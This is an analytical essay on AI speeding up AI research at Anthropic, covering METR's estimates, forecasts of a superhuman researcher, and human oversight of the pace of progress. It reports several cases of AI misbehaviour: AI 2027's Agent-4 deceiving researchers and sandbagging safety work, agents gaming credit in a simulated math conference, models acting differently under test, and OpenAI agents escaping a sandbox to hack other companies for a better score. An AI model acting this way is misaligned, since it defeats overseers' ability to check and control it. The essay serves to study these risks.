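Based on the index and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

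### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Besides AI, more chips, more people or better luck with ideas could also speed up progress. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

The interviews support both kinds of explanation. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

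People still do the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the main parts of model training on its own, though researchers had seen early signs of such contributions. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but that finding covers only the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

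Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful because they measure software progress directly, without relying on benchmarks that newer models have nearly mastered.

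METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, and kept control of its conclusions. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Earlier, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, according to Brinsa. That statement left out details that appeared in a private version of the company's risk report, which gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly already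 crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI has sped up researchers' work by a factor of about 10. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

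Cotra first converts the speed-up in overall progress into a speed-up in software progress. If a company's hardware triples each year and its software efficiency quadruples, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute has to grow 144-fold. If hardware still only triples, software efficiency has to grow 48-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.8 times as fast as fourfold growth. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times. She widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

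This step assumes that each point on the index represents the same percentage gain in effective compute, at high scores as well as low ones. If points have become easier to gain, perhaps because developers now train on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, software progress has sped up less than the calculation implies.

Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in research, and that computing power has kept growing at its usual rate. Under these assumptions, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

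Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. At the old pace, new staff and new chips made up for the growing difficulty. At a faster pace, the easy ideas run out sooner, but the company does not hire any faster, so AI has to make up the difference. Suppose keeping up the old pace took twice as much research effort each year, and software now improves 2.5 times as fast. The required uplift then starts at about 6, reaches 10 after three months and 18 after six. Her figure of 10 therefore depends on both how fast the new pace is and how long it has lasted.

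Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people waste time coordinating and duplicating each other's work. She says her estimate fits the figure of 12 from the Slack polls, but this is weak support because the polls were about speed, and METR's survey suggests that reported gains in speed exceed gains in value.

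Kwa uses a simpler formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, researchers need to be only 3.5 times faster to double the pace. Cotra's figure for the same doubling is almost three times as high, mainly because Kwa leaves out the first and last of her steps. He applies the formula directly to overall progress and ignores the extra difficulty that faster progress creates.

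### If computing power matters more than labour

The result is very sensitive to the weight on labour. If the pace of software progress rises with labour to the power w, speeding it up by a factor of s requires an uplift of s^(1/w). The table leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and including it would raise every figure.

| Weight on labour | Uplift if software progress is 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
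|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| One-third | 8 times | 16 times | 27 times |
| One-quarter | 16 times | 39 times | 81 times |

A weight of one-third for labour matches Ho and Whitfill's guess that leading companies spend two-thirds of their research money on computing power. With that weight, if AI caused the whole threefold speed-up in software, it would have made researchers 27 times faster, which is more than twice what Anthropic's employees claim in an informal poll. People who think labour matters this little should therefore doubt that AI caused the whole acceleration, unless they believe in an uplift that large.

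The same low weight on labour makes future acceleration harder. Doubling the labour again makes software progress 41% faster if the weight is one-half, but only 26% faster if it is one-third. A high estimate of today's uplift is therefore consistent with a cautious forecast of future acceleration.

The acceleration is also evidence about whether limited computing power puts a hard ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research. If labour could at most double the rate of software progress, AI could not have made it 2.8 times as fast. Either the ceiling is higher than a doubling, or part of Anthropic's acceleration has another cause. METR's evidence is too uncertain to rule out a ceiling of 3 or 4 times the original rate, which would leave little room for further gains from labour alone.

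### Forecasts of a superhuman researcher in 2027

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound quickly. If it does, she argues, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, changed their forecasts five days after METR's assessment came out. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about the result of attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI. This put Anthropic five months ahead of their scenario. Before the change, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar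 work before 2028.

They used several methods besides the extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
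| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming software alone can cause an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The five methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most extend trends from the same company over roughly the same year, and METR's assessment influenced the group's overall forecast more than any other single factor. If Anthropic's acceleration turned out to be much smaller or temporary, several of the dates would move later together.

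February 2027, the earliest date, also has the weakest basis. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. When a result this unlikely occurs, the model may be wrong. Keeping only the few runs that match the result assumes that the model describes the world well and that progress happened to be fast. When the group also required runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later. The group looked for the mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

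According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document published with one of its models six weeks before METR's report.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

A pseudonymous writer argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, that the acceleration at Anthropic may have come from large-scale reasoning training, which benefited it a year later than its rivals, rather than from coding agents. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their own rate of progress roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and nobody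 credits coding agents for the change in 2024, because the agents of the time were not good enough.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a new training method can produce a lasting change in the speed of progress without AI doing any of the research. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, and a separate trend line for reasoning models fit the data best. Those models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

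METR estimates that AI caused most of the acceleration by October, which would answer this argument if the basis for the estimate were public. Outsiders can instead look for a second acceleration at OpenAI, whose researchers also use agents heavily. nostalgebraist does not see one in the public scores, but those scores are sparse. Agents also became much better only recently, so their effect may not have reached released models yet.

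An index that follows the best available model can also speed up when a faster-improving company takes the lead, even if no company's own progress has sped up. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised 8-fold in 2026.

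### Benchmarks, secrecy and a share sale

A model can improve quickly on benchmarks and slowly elsewhere. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's analysis mostly cover maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Much of AI research is also checkable, so a speed-up confined to checkable work could still affect the pace of AI progress, but it would be little evidence of faster improvement at choosing good research directions.

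The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Scores near the top of a benchmark can hide an acceleration as easily as exaggerate one, because the best models have little room left to improve their scores.

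Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings. Investors may pay more for a company that appears to be pulling ahead, so Anthropic had a reason to welcome an estimate of doubled progress. But the same estimate invites regulation, and Anthropic's public estimate in August had been lower than its private one. The share sale is therefore a reason to want to see the hidden evidence, but not much of a reason to think METR's figure is too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

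### A jump or a compounding trend

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was much better than the company's previous models. If it was a one-time jump, a trend line that includes it would look steep even if progress then returned to its old speed. Mowshowitz says the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump, but the unreleased models METR added are not, because they kept improving at the faster rate.

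A jump and a steeper trend could both have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a new trend. The trend after the jump was 1.63 times as steep as before, or 1.69 times if the change in slope began ten weeks later. Both figures are well below 1.9 but still a clear acceleration. The points on the graph have large errors, so dprkay does not rule out that the whole pattern is noise.

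A few more model scores would help distinguish between these accounts. In METR's main analysis, the index has been rising by about 29 points a year, which implies a rate of about 15 points a year before October 2025. The table shows how much the index would rise from now on under three assumptions. Under the third, the rate starts at 29 points a year and doubles over the next twelve months.

| What happens next | Points gained in 6 months | Points gained in 12 months |
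|---|---|---|
| Progress returns to its old speed after a one-time jump | 7.5 | 15 |
| Progress continues at the new speed | 14.5 | 29 |
| Progress keeps accelerating | 17 | 42 |

Six months would probably be enough to detect a return to the old speed, but not to tell steady progress from accelerating progress. Those two would differ by less than 3 points by then, and two versions of what seems to be the same model already differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points on METR's graph. After a year, steady and accelerating progress would differ by 13 points, if the benchmarks could still measure the difference. A superhuman AI researcher might already exist by that time, according to the AI Futures Project's forecast.

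Anthropic could provide better evidence sooner. If it published the training compute behind each model, outsiders could see how much of the jump at Mythos came from a larger training run. It could also train models of several sizes with the same computing power, using its training methods from each of October 2024, 2025 and 2026. This would measure software progress directly. If the gain in the last year was no larger than in the year before, some other cause must explain the index. If it was larger, quarterly results would show whether software progress was still speeding up.

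The dates on which employees got access to each new model would help test what is causing the acceleration. Better tools take time to produce better models, because researchers have to learn to use them and training runs are long. For improvements to the main stage of training, dprkay guesses a delay of three to six months. If AI is driving the acceleration, progress should speed up some months after each major internal release. An acceleration caused by a late benefit from reasoning training or a burst of hiring would not follow those dates. The same data from OpenAI and Google would show whether companies with similar agents are speeding up in the same way.

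Companies could also repeat METR's trial by comparing newer models with older ones. Few researchers would now agree to work without AI, but some might agree to use the previous year's models for a month. A company could randomly choose which teams use the older models, give every team the same computing power, and have the results judged by reviewers who don't know which models each team used. If newer models have made researchers several times faster, the teams with older ones should fall behind within weeks.

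## What losing human control over the pace would look like

To control the pace of AI progress, people have to be able to see how fast AI is advancing, decide whether to slow it, and make that decision hold. A company's speed doesn't show whether it could stop, so people haven't necessarily lost control even though METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025.

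Any one of these can fail while the other two work. If a company keeps its best model to itself and uses it for research, the government may be willing and able to step in but learn about the acceleration a year late. Toner and colleagues think research could speed up enormously in secret, with few effects that outsiders could notice until the resulting systems began operating in the world.

People might also see the acceleration and fail to decide anything. Fist and colleagues point out that "pacing" is vague and could cover many policies, and that slowing down could mean giving up economic growth and new cures. A government could spend two years weighing this while AI kept advancing.

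People might also decide to slow AI progress and then find that the decision has little effect. If several governments agreed to slow down and one company carried on in secret, AI would keep advancing at that company's speed. Anthropic says training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

Losing control over the pace is different from losing control of an AI system. If an agent deletes a company's files against orders, it is out of control, but its developers can shut it down, fix it and continue at whatever speed they like. People can lose control over the pace even when every AI system does what its owner asks, if every owner asks for faster research and none of them can stop without falling behind the others.

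Public statements often conflate losing control of AI systems with losing control over the pace of AI progress. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards systems that could build themselves. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says he wants countries to adopt the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Companies with perfectly obedient AI systems could meet that standard and still be unable to stop racing each other.

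Losing control over the pace could lead to losing control of a system, because people would have less time to find and fix flaws. AISI thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and sees no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Researchers may develop better methods, but they will have less time to do so if AI advances faster.

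### A 90-day safety test

Suppose a company gives each new model to safety testers for 90 days and continues its research in the meantime. The table shows how much progress the company makes before the testers report, measured by how long that progress would have taken at the old pace.

| Pace of progress | Progress during a 90-day test | Length of test that covers only three months of progress |
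|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months | 90 days |
| 2 times | 6 months | 45 days |
| 4 times | 1 year | 22 days |
| 12 times | 3 years | About a week |

At twelve times the old pace, the testers would be reporting on a model as outdated as a three-year-old model used to be. Three years is about the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Even if everything in the report was correct, people might learn very little from it about the model the company was using by then.

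The table assumes that the pace stays the same during the test. In the earlier example of an explosion, with r at about 1.4, software efficiency doubled once in the first three months. If a three-month test began after five doublings, about ten months in, efficiency would double between three and four more times during the test.

The company could instead stop its research until the test was over. The report would then be up to date, but the company would give up what used to be six months of progress if research were running at twice the old pace, or three years of progress at twelve times the old pace. The faster research went, the more progress the company would give up by following the same safety rule.

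### When approval becomes a formality

Besides testing finished models, people have to review the research that goes into them. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American lab would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, mostly AI.

If 4,000 people had to review the work of 200,000 agents, each person would be responsible for 50. Even if they did nothing else for eight hours, they would have less than ten minutes to check each agent's work for the day. That is long enough to see that the tests passed, but not to work out whether they were the right tests. People would still sign off on every result, so the company's procedures would look the same on paper.

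Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, call the shortfall the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can increase the amount of oversight needed, because agents produce more code and experiments each day and because each decision may matter more if the next model is a bigger improvement. It can also reduce the amount of oversight people achieve, because a company may employ fewer researchers, and those who stay may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves. Some results may also use mathematics that none of the researchers know.

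But automation could narrow the gap. Agents leave extensive logs, and companies can watch them constantly, which human employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. Chan and colleagues compare this to the invention of higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex programs that still did roughly what they intended. But the gap narrows only if companies use the extra time for checking, and they may prefer to make their models more capable.

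Good records don't help much if people read them too late. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), an analyst's second-hand account, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a hundred AI agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, and people didn't read the complaints until afterwards.

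*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* gives three reasons for treating automated research as a new kind of risk: the amount of work to supervise, the possibility that progress will keep speeding up, and the possibility that dangerous capabilities, such as those needed for cyberattacks, will arrive sooner.

### When nobody can afford to slow down

A company that takes the time for careful review may fall behind. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects.

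Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race each other. If each would also prefer to race no matter what the other does, both will race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down would not solve it, because each company would gain by breaking the promise.

Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. If its rivals feel the same, the companies are in what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each wants to slow down as long as the others do. They might still all race because none can tell what the others are doing. Better information could be enough to end that kind of race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody would also have to penalise the companies that kept racing.

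It is hard to tell whether the companies would really slow down if their rivals did, since a company can say it would without giving anything up while the others carry on. Scientific American quotes one person who doubted that a rival American company would ever slow down, let alone China. It also reports that Anthropic called for the option of a pause only days after filing confidentially to sell shares, which made some researchers suspect that the call was a business strategy.

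Faster progress also means that a company that slows down alone falls further behind. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months. It would end up three months behind. If the rival was progressing at twelve times the old pace, those three months would amount to three years of progress at the old pace.

### When AI systems shape their successors

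A company that cannot review everything may have AI do the reviewing. People then depend on systems that earlier AI systems helped build. AISI notes that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation shapes the next.

Today's models occasionally act in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic worries that as models build their successors, these failures could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

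Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, and each new generation misbehaves three times as often as the one before. A test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem in the original model, 74% in the second generation, 41% in the third, and 7% in the fourth. If people build a new generation each year, they will probably notice the problem within three years and have time to fix it. If AI builds one each month, the fourth generation arrives just as a 90-day test of the original model is ending.

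These figures are reliable only if a model behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. Chan and colleagues point out that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A model that misbehaved only when it thought nobody was checking could pass every test. Some people at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe also worried that AI agents might use automated research to pursue their own goals. People would then still read reports and approve new models, but without knowing what they were approving.

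No AI system has yet built its own successor without human involvement, so there is much less evidence for this danger than for rushed review or competition. The danger could also be the hardest to notice, because people would think they still had all three abilities.

### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic describes three ways the next few years could go. In one, which it thinks is unlikely, progress stalls, perhaps because models never develop good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. People would then have the most time to adapt, though even today's models would keep them busy. In its first weeks, a project using Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than people could patch them.

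In another scenario, AI does most of the research while people still set directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks the evidence points toward this scenario. People could slow research by giving fewer directions, but rushed review and competition could make that difficult.

In the most extreme future, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on how much computing power they have and how quickly they find better ways to use it. People mostly check the work of a "virtual lab" run by AI. Anthropic admits that people might be unable to build tools to tell whether alignment was getting better or worse. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote this account, put the chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*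 (2026).

### The account in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a much more detailed story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 OpenBrain develops Agent-3, an AI that writes code better than any person, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By June most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute much, and they wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress.

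In September OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them. For instance, it does better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. A whistleblower leaks the findings, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival about two months behind.

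The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 working, and it designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims instead of people's. By 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4. Researchers confirm that it has been deceiving them and replace it with systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, and a very small group of people controls enormously powerful AI.

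All three dangers appear in this story. By June, human review is nearly useless, the Chinese rival makes it risky to stop, and Agent-4 will shape its successor unless someone stops it. But people still have some control even in October. They know there is a problem, partly because of a leak, and in one ending they decide to slow down and succeed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues based the scenario partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people acted out how events might unfold. They call it one of many possible futures. When they published it, 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, but their median estimates were later. They wrote the slowdown ending second because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome too, so having two endings doesn't imply that both are equally likely.

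### How sudden and visible the change would be

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects a change about as sudden as the one in AI 2027. He thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and that automated research would then produce an enormous amount of progress in a single year. AISI is much more cautious in its primer, warning that AI could advance faster than people can measure its abilities, assess the risks and test safety measures, but adding that progress could also slow down.

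Losing control of the pace might look gradual from outside the AI companies even if it happened suddenly inside them. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot remove the need to wait decades to learn a drug's long-term effects, or bring an election forward. Such limits would still set the pace of most people's lives. So if daily life looked normal, that would be poor evidence that people still controlled the pace of AI progress.

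How soon an AI that is excellent at AI research would affect the wider world depends partly on whether it is also good at other things. Participants in the workshop held by Toner and colleagues disagreed about whether it would be. If it could learn new fields from very little data, the effects might follow almost immediately. If it needed a lot of new data and slow trial and error in each field, governments would have time to respond, provided they knew what was coming.

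### Signs, and who could see them

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and how well people oversee it. The table shows some of the measures most relevant to human control over the pace.

| Sign | What it could mean | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI has more influence over major decisions, such as which training runs to start | People are approving choices that AI has made | The company, and governments if it reports to them confidentially |
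| AI's work contains more defects, even after human review | Reviewers are missing things | The company, if it goes back and checks |
| AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour more often | People need to watch them more closely | The company, and governments if it reports to them confidentially |
| AI may take more actions without human approval | The company is removing points at which people could intervene | The company |
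| Researchers spend less time on oversight | Review is becoming a formality | The company, if it tracks their time |
| More computing power goes to running AI agents internally | Agents are taking over research from people | The company, and outsiders roughly |
| The company employs fewer researchers | There are fewer people to do the checking | Outsiders, roughly, from public sources |

Most of these signs are ambiguous alone. A company might find more attempts at sabotage because it has got better at detecting them. It might keep employing all its researchers long after agents have taken over their work. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend looking at several signs together. For example, it would be a serious warning if AI were making more of the major decisions while its work was becoming less reliable.

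Outsiders can most easily see what released models can do. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. Woollacott reports that the doubling time had dropped below five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Anthropic cites a similar change for software tasks, from a doubling every seven months to one every four. These trends are good evidence that AI is advancing faster, but not evidence of whether anyone could slow it.

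People depend mostly on what companies choose to tell them to judge whether humans are losing control over the pace of AI progress. Toner and colleagues call this information patchy. Companies have little reason to put much effort into collecting it, some of it is commercially sensitive, and they may publish whatever supports the story they want investors to hear. Stricter laws might help, but they could also lead companies' lawyers to stop the informal sharing with governments that already happens. Anthropic has begun publishing figures on how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. It plans to let outside evaluators verify these figures.

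Even complete information might not settle in time whether AI progress will explode or plateau. Toner and colleagues found that people on either side could explain away evidence against their view. If AI automates a new set of tasks, people who expect an explosion see progress towards automating the rest, while people who expect a plateau think AI is finishing the easy tasks and will then get stuck. If AI fails at something, those who expect a plateau see a lasting limit, while those who expect an explosion see a software problem that somebody will soon fix. The best evidence would come from tests of whether AI can lead a whole research programme, but as of January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no such tests, and AI might pass them only shortly before it automated everything.

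METR had similar trouble inside Anthropic. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. So people may have to decide whether to slow AI research before they know whether it will lead to an explosion.

The 14 measures would help people see what was happening, but none of them would show how quickly a company could stop a training run if ordered to, or whether a decision to slow down would last.

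### How much control there is to lose

No government or company sets the pace of AI today, so one could reasonably object that people have no control to lose. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on global safeguards but needs the United States and China on board. Still, research has been limited by how fast human researchers could do it. Nobody chose that limit, but it gave governments time to react without having to slow anything down.

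Losing control over the pace would be a matter of degree. One way to measure the loss is by how far AI advances in the time people take to notice a problem, agree on a response and enforce it. Suppose this takes a year, and effective compute grows twelvefold a year at the old pace. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 144-fold before the response took effect, and at four times the pace, about 20,000-fold. If METR's estimate is right and governments have not become any quicker, people have already lost some control over the pace at Anthropic by this measure.

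Even if AI did all the research, a shortage of chips might limit the pace of progress and give people a new way to control it. If the pace depended almost entirely on computing power, whoever controlled the chips could have more influence over AI progress than anyone has now. Toner and colleagues expect the supply chain for computing power to become a crucial strategic resource in that case.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that even complete automation of individual tasks would bring a sudden change. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, he says, but they still need programmers and deliver software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which nobody can specify clearly, and he thinks this bottleneck is good because it gives people chances to intervene. He makes an exception for full recursive self-improvement, in which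 AI would keep improving itself without people in the loop. He would rather regulate that closed loop than limit computing power.

Other critics think the whole subject is hype. According to Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "recursive self-improvement" hype train. The companies do have something to gain from dramatic predictions, but the worry extends beyond their publicity. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reports interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their concern doesn't establish how likely the risk is.

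Faster research could also make AI safer. Agents might find new safety methods and better ways for people to check their work. Anthropic suggests that models might be wise enough to halt development themselves if they could not make it safe. But Chan and colleagues think safety research may not speed up as much as other AI research, because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Agents did well on Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem, but there they had a clear score to aim for.

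Some safety work also cannot go much faster. Suppose AI could do half of a 90-day test twelve times as fast, but the other half depended on people and still took 45 days. The whole test would then take about 49 days. If AI progress were also twelve times as fast, AI would advance during the test by as much as it once did in about 19 months, compared with three months' worth during the original test.

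## Whether people could still slow AI research down

In July 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its models. Its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause. So a leading company can still stop training if it is alarmed enough. But OpenAI alone decided how long to pause, and nothing required its rivals to pause too.

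People could also slow research through outside evaluators, laws, control over chips, and agreements between countries. All of these work better while research still needs many chips and moves slowly enough for people to follow.

### Company thresholds for automated research

Several AI companies have said in advance what they will do once AI speeds up or takes over their research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, includes a threshold for this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic would meet the threshold if it had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it made as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

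For the second test, Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest progress it ever sustained without that help. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so buying more chips would not be enough. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic can meet the test by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one, which matters because by the time a new model's benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished.

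Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had accelerated progress by a factor of less than 2. METR thought this was an understatement, since it had calculated 1.97 from the private version. METR still agreed that the models Anthropic had by mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed its threshold. The dispute was therefore more about public disclosure than about the danger in July, because readers could not tell from "less than 2" whether Anthropic was far from its threshold or almost at it.

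METR had already criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, so the public learned of it from a document written for investors. In the filing, Anthropic does not name the future models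 or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

Cotra had argued four days earlier that METR's findings already put the company over the threshold in its policy. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is slightly below a doubling, but a doubling is well within the margin of error. Because the policy counts expectations, applying it does not require establishing whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.

### What a company has to do when it meets the threshold

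Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research, regular tests of whether its models have hidden aims, and risk reports reviewed by outsiders. These measures would help people see what was happening, but none of them would slow the research. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

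An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in force in March 2025, had stricter written terms. It set one threshold for fully automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating progress, and it required safeguards for both. Anthropic (2026) described the February 2026 rewrite as an effort to keep what had worked and make the company more accountable.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 have similar thresholds, but they attach different consequences.

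| Company | What triggers the rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI, or a model that could replace all its researchers | More monitoring, security work, safety testing and reporting |
| OpenAI, "High" level | A model as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
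| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale use, including use inside the company |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security, and the same kind of review |

OpenAI's rule is the only one of these that requires a company to stop developing AI, but it may take effect very late. One of its triggers is progress in a fifth of the time it once took, or five times the pace. If that pace had to last three months before the rule applied, OpenAI would by then have made as much progress as it once made in 15 months. The other trigger, a superhuman AI researcher, might come sooner, but somebody would have to recognise one. Anthropic's rule applies earlier but requires less of the company.

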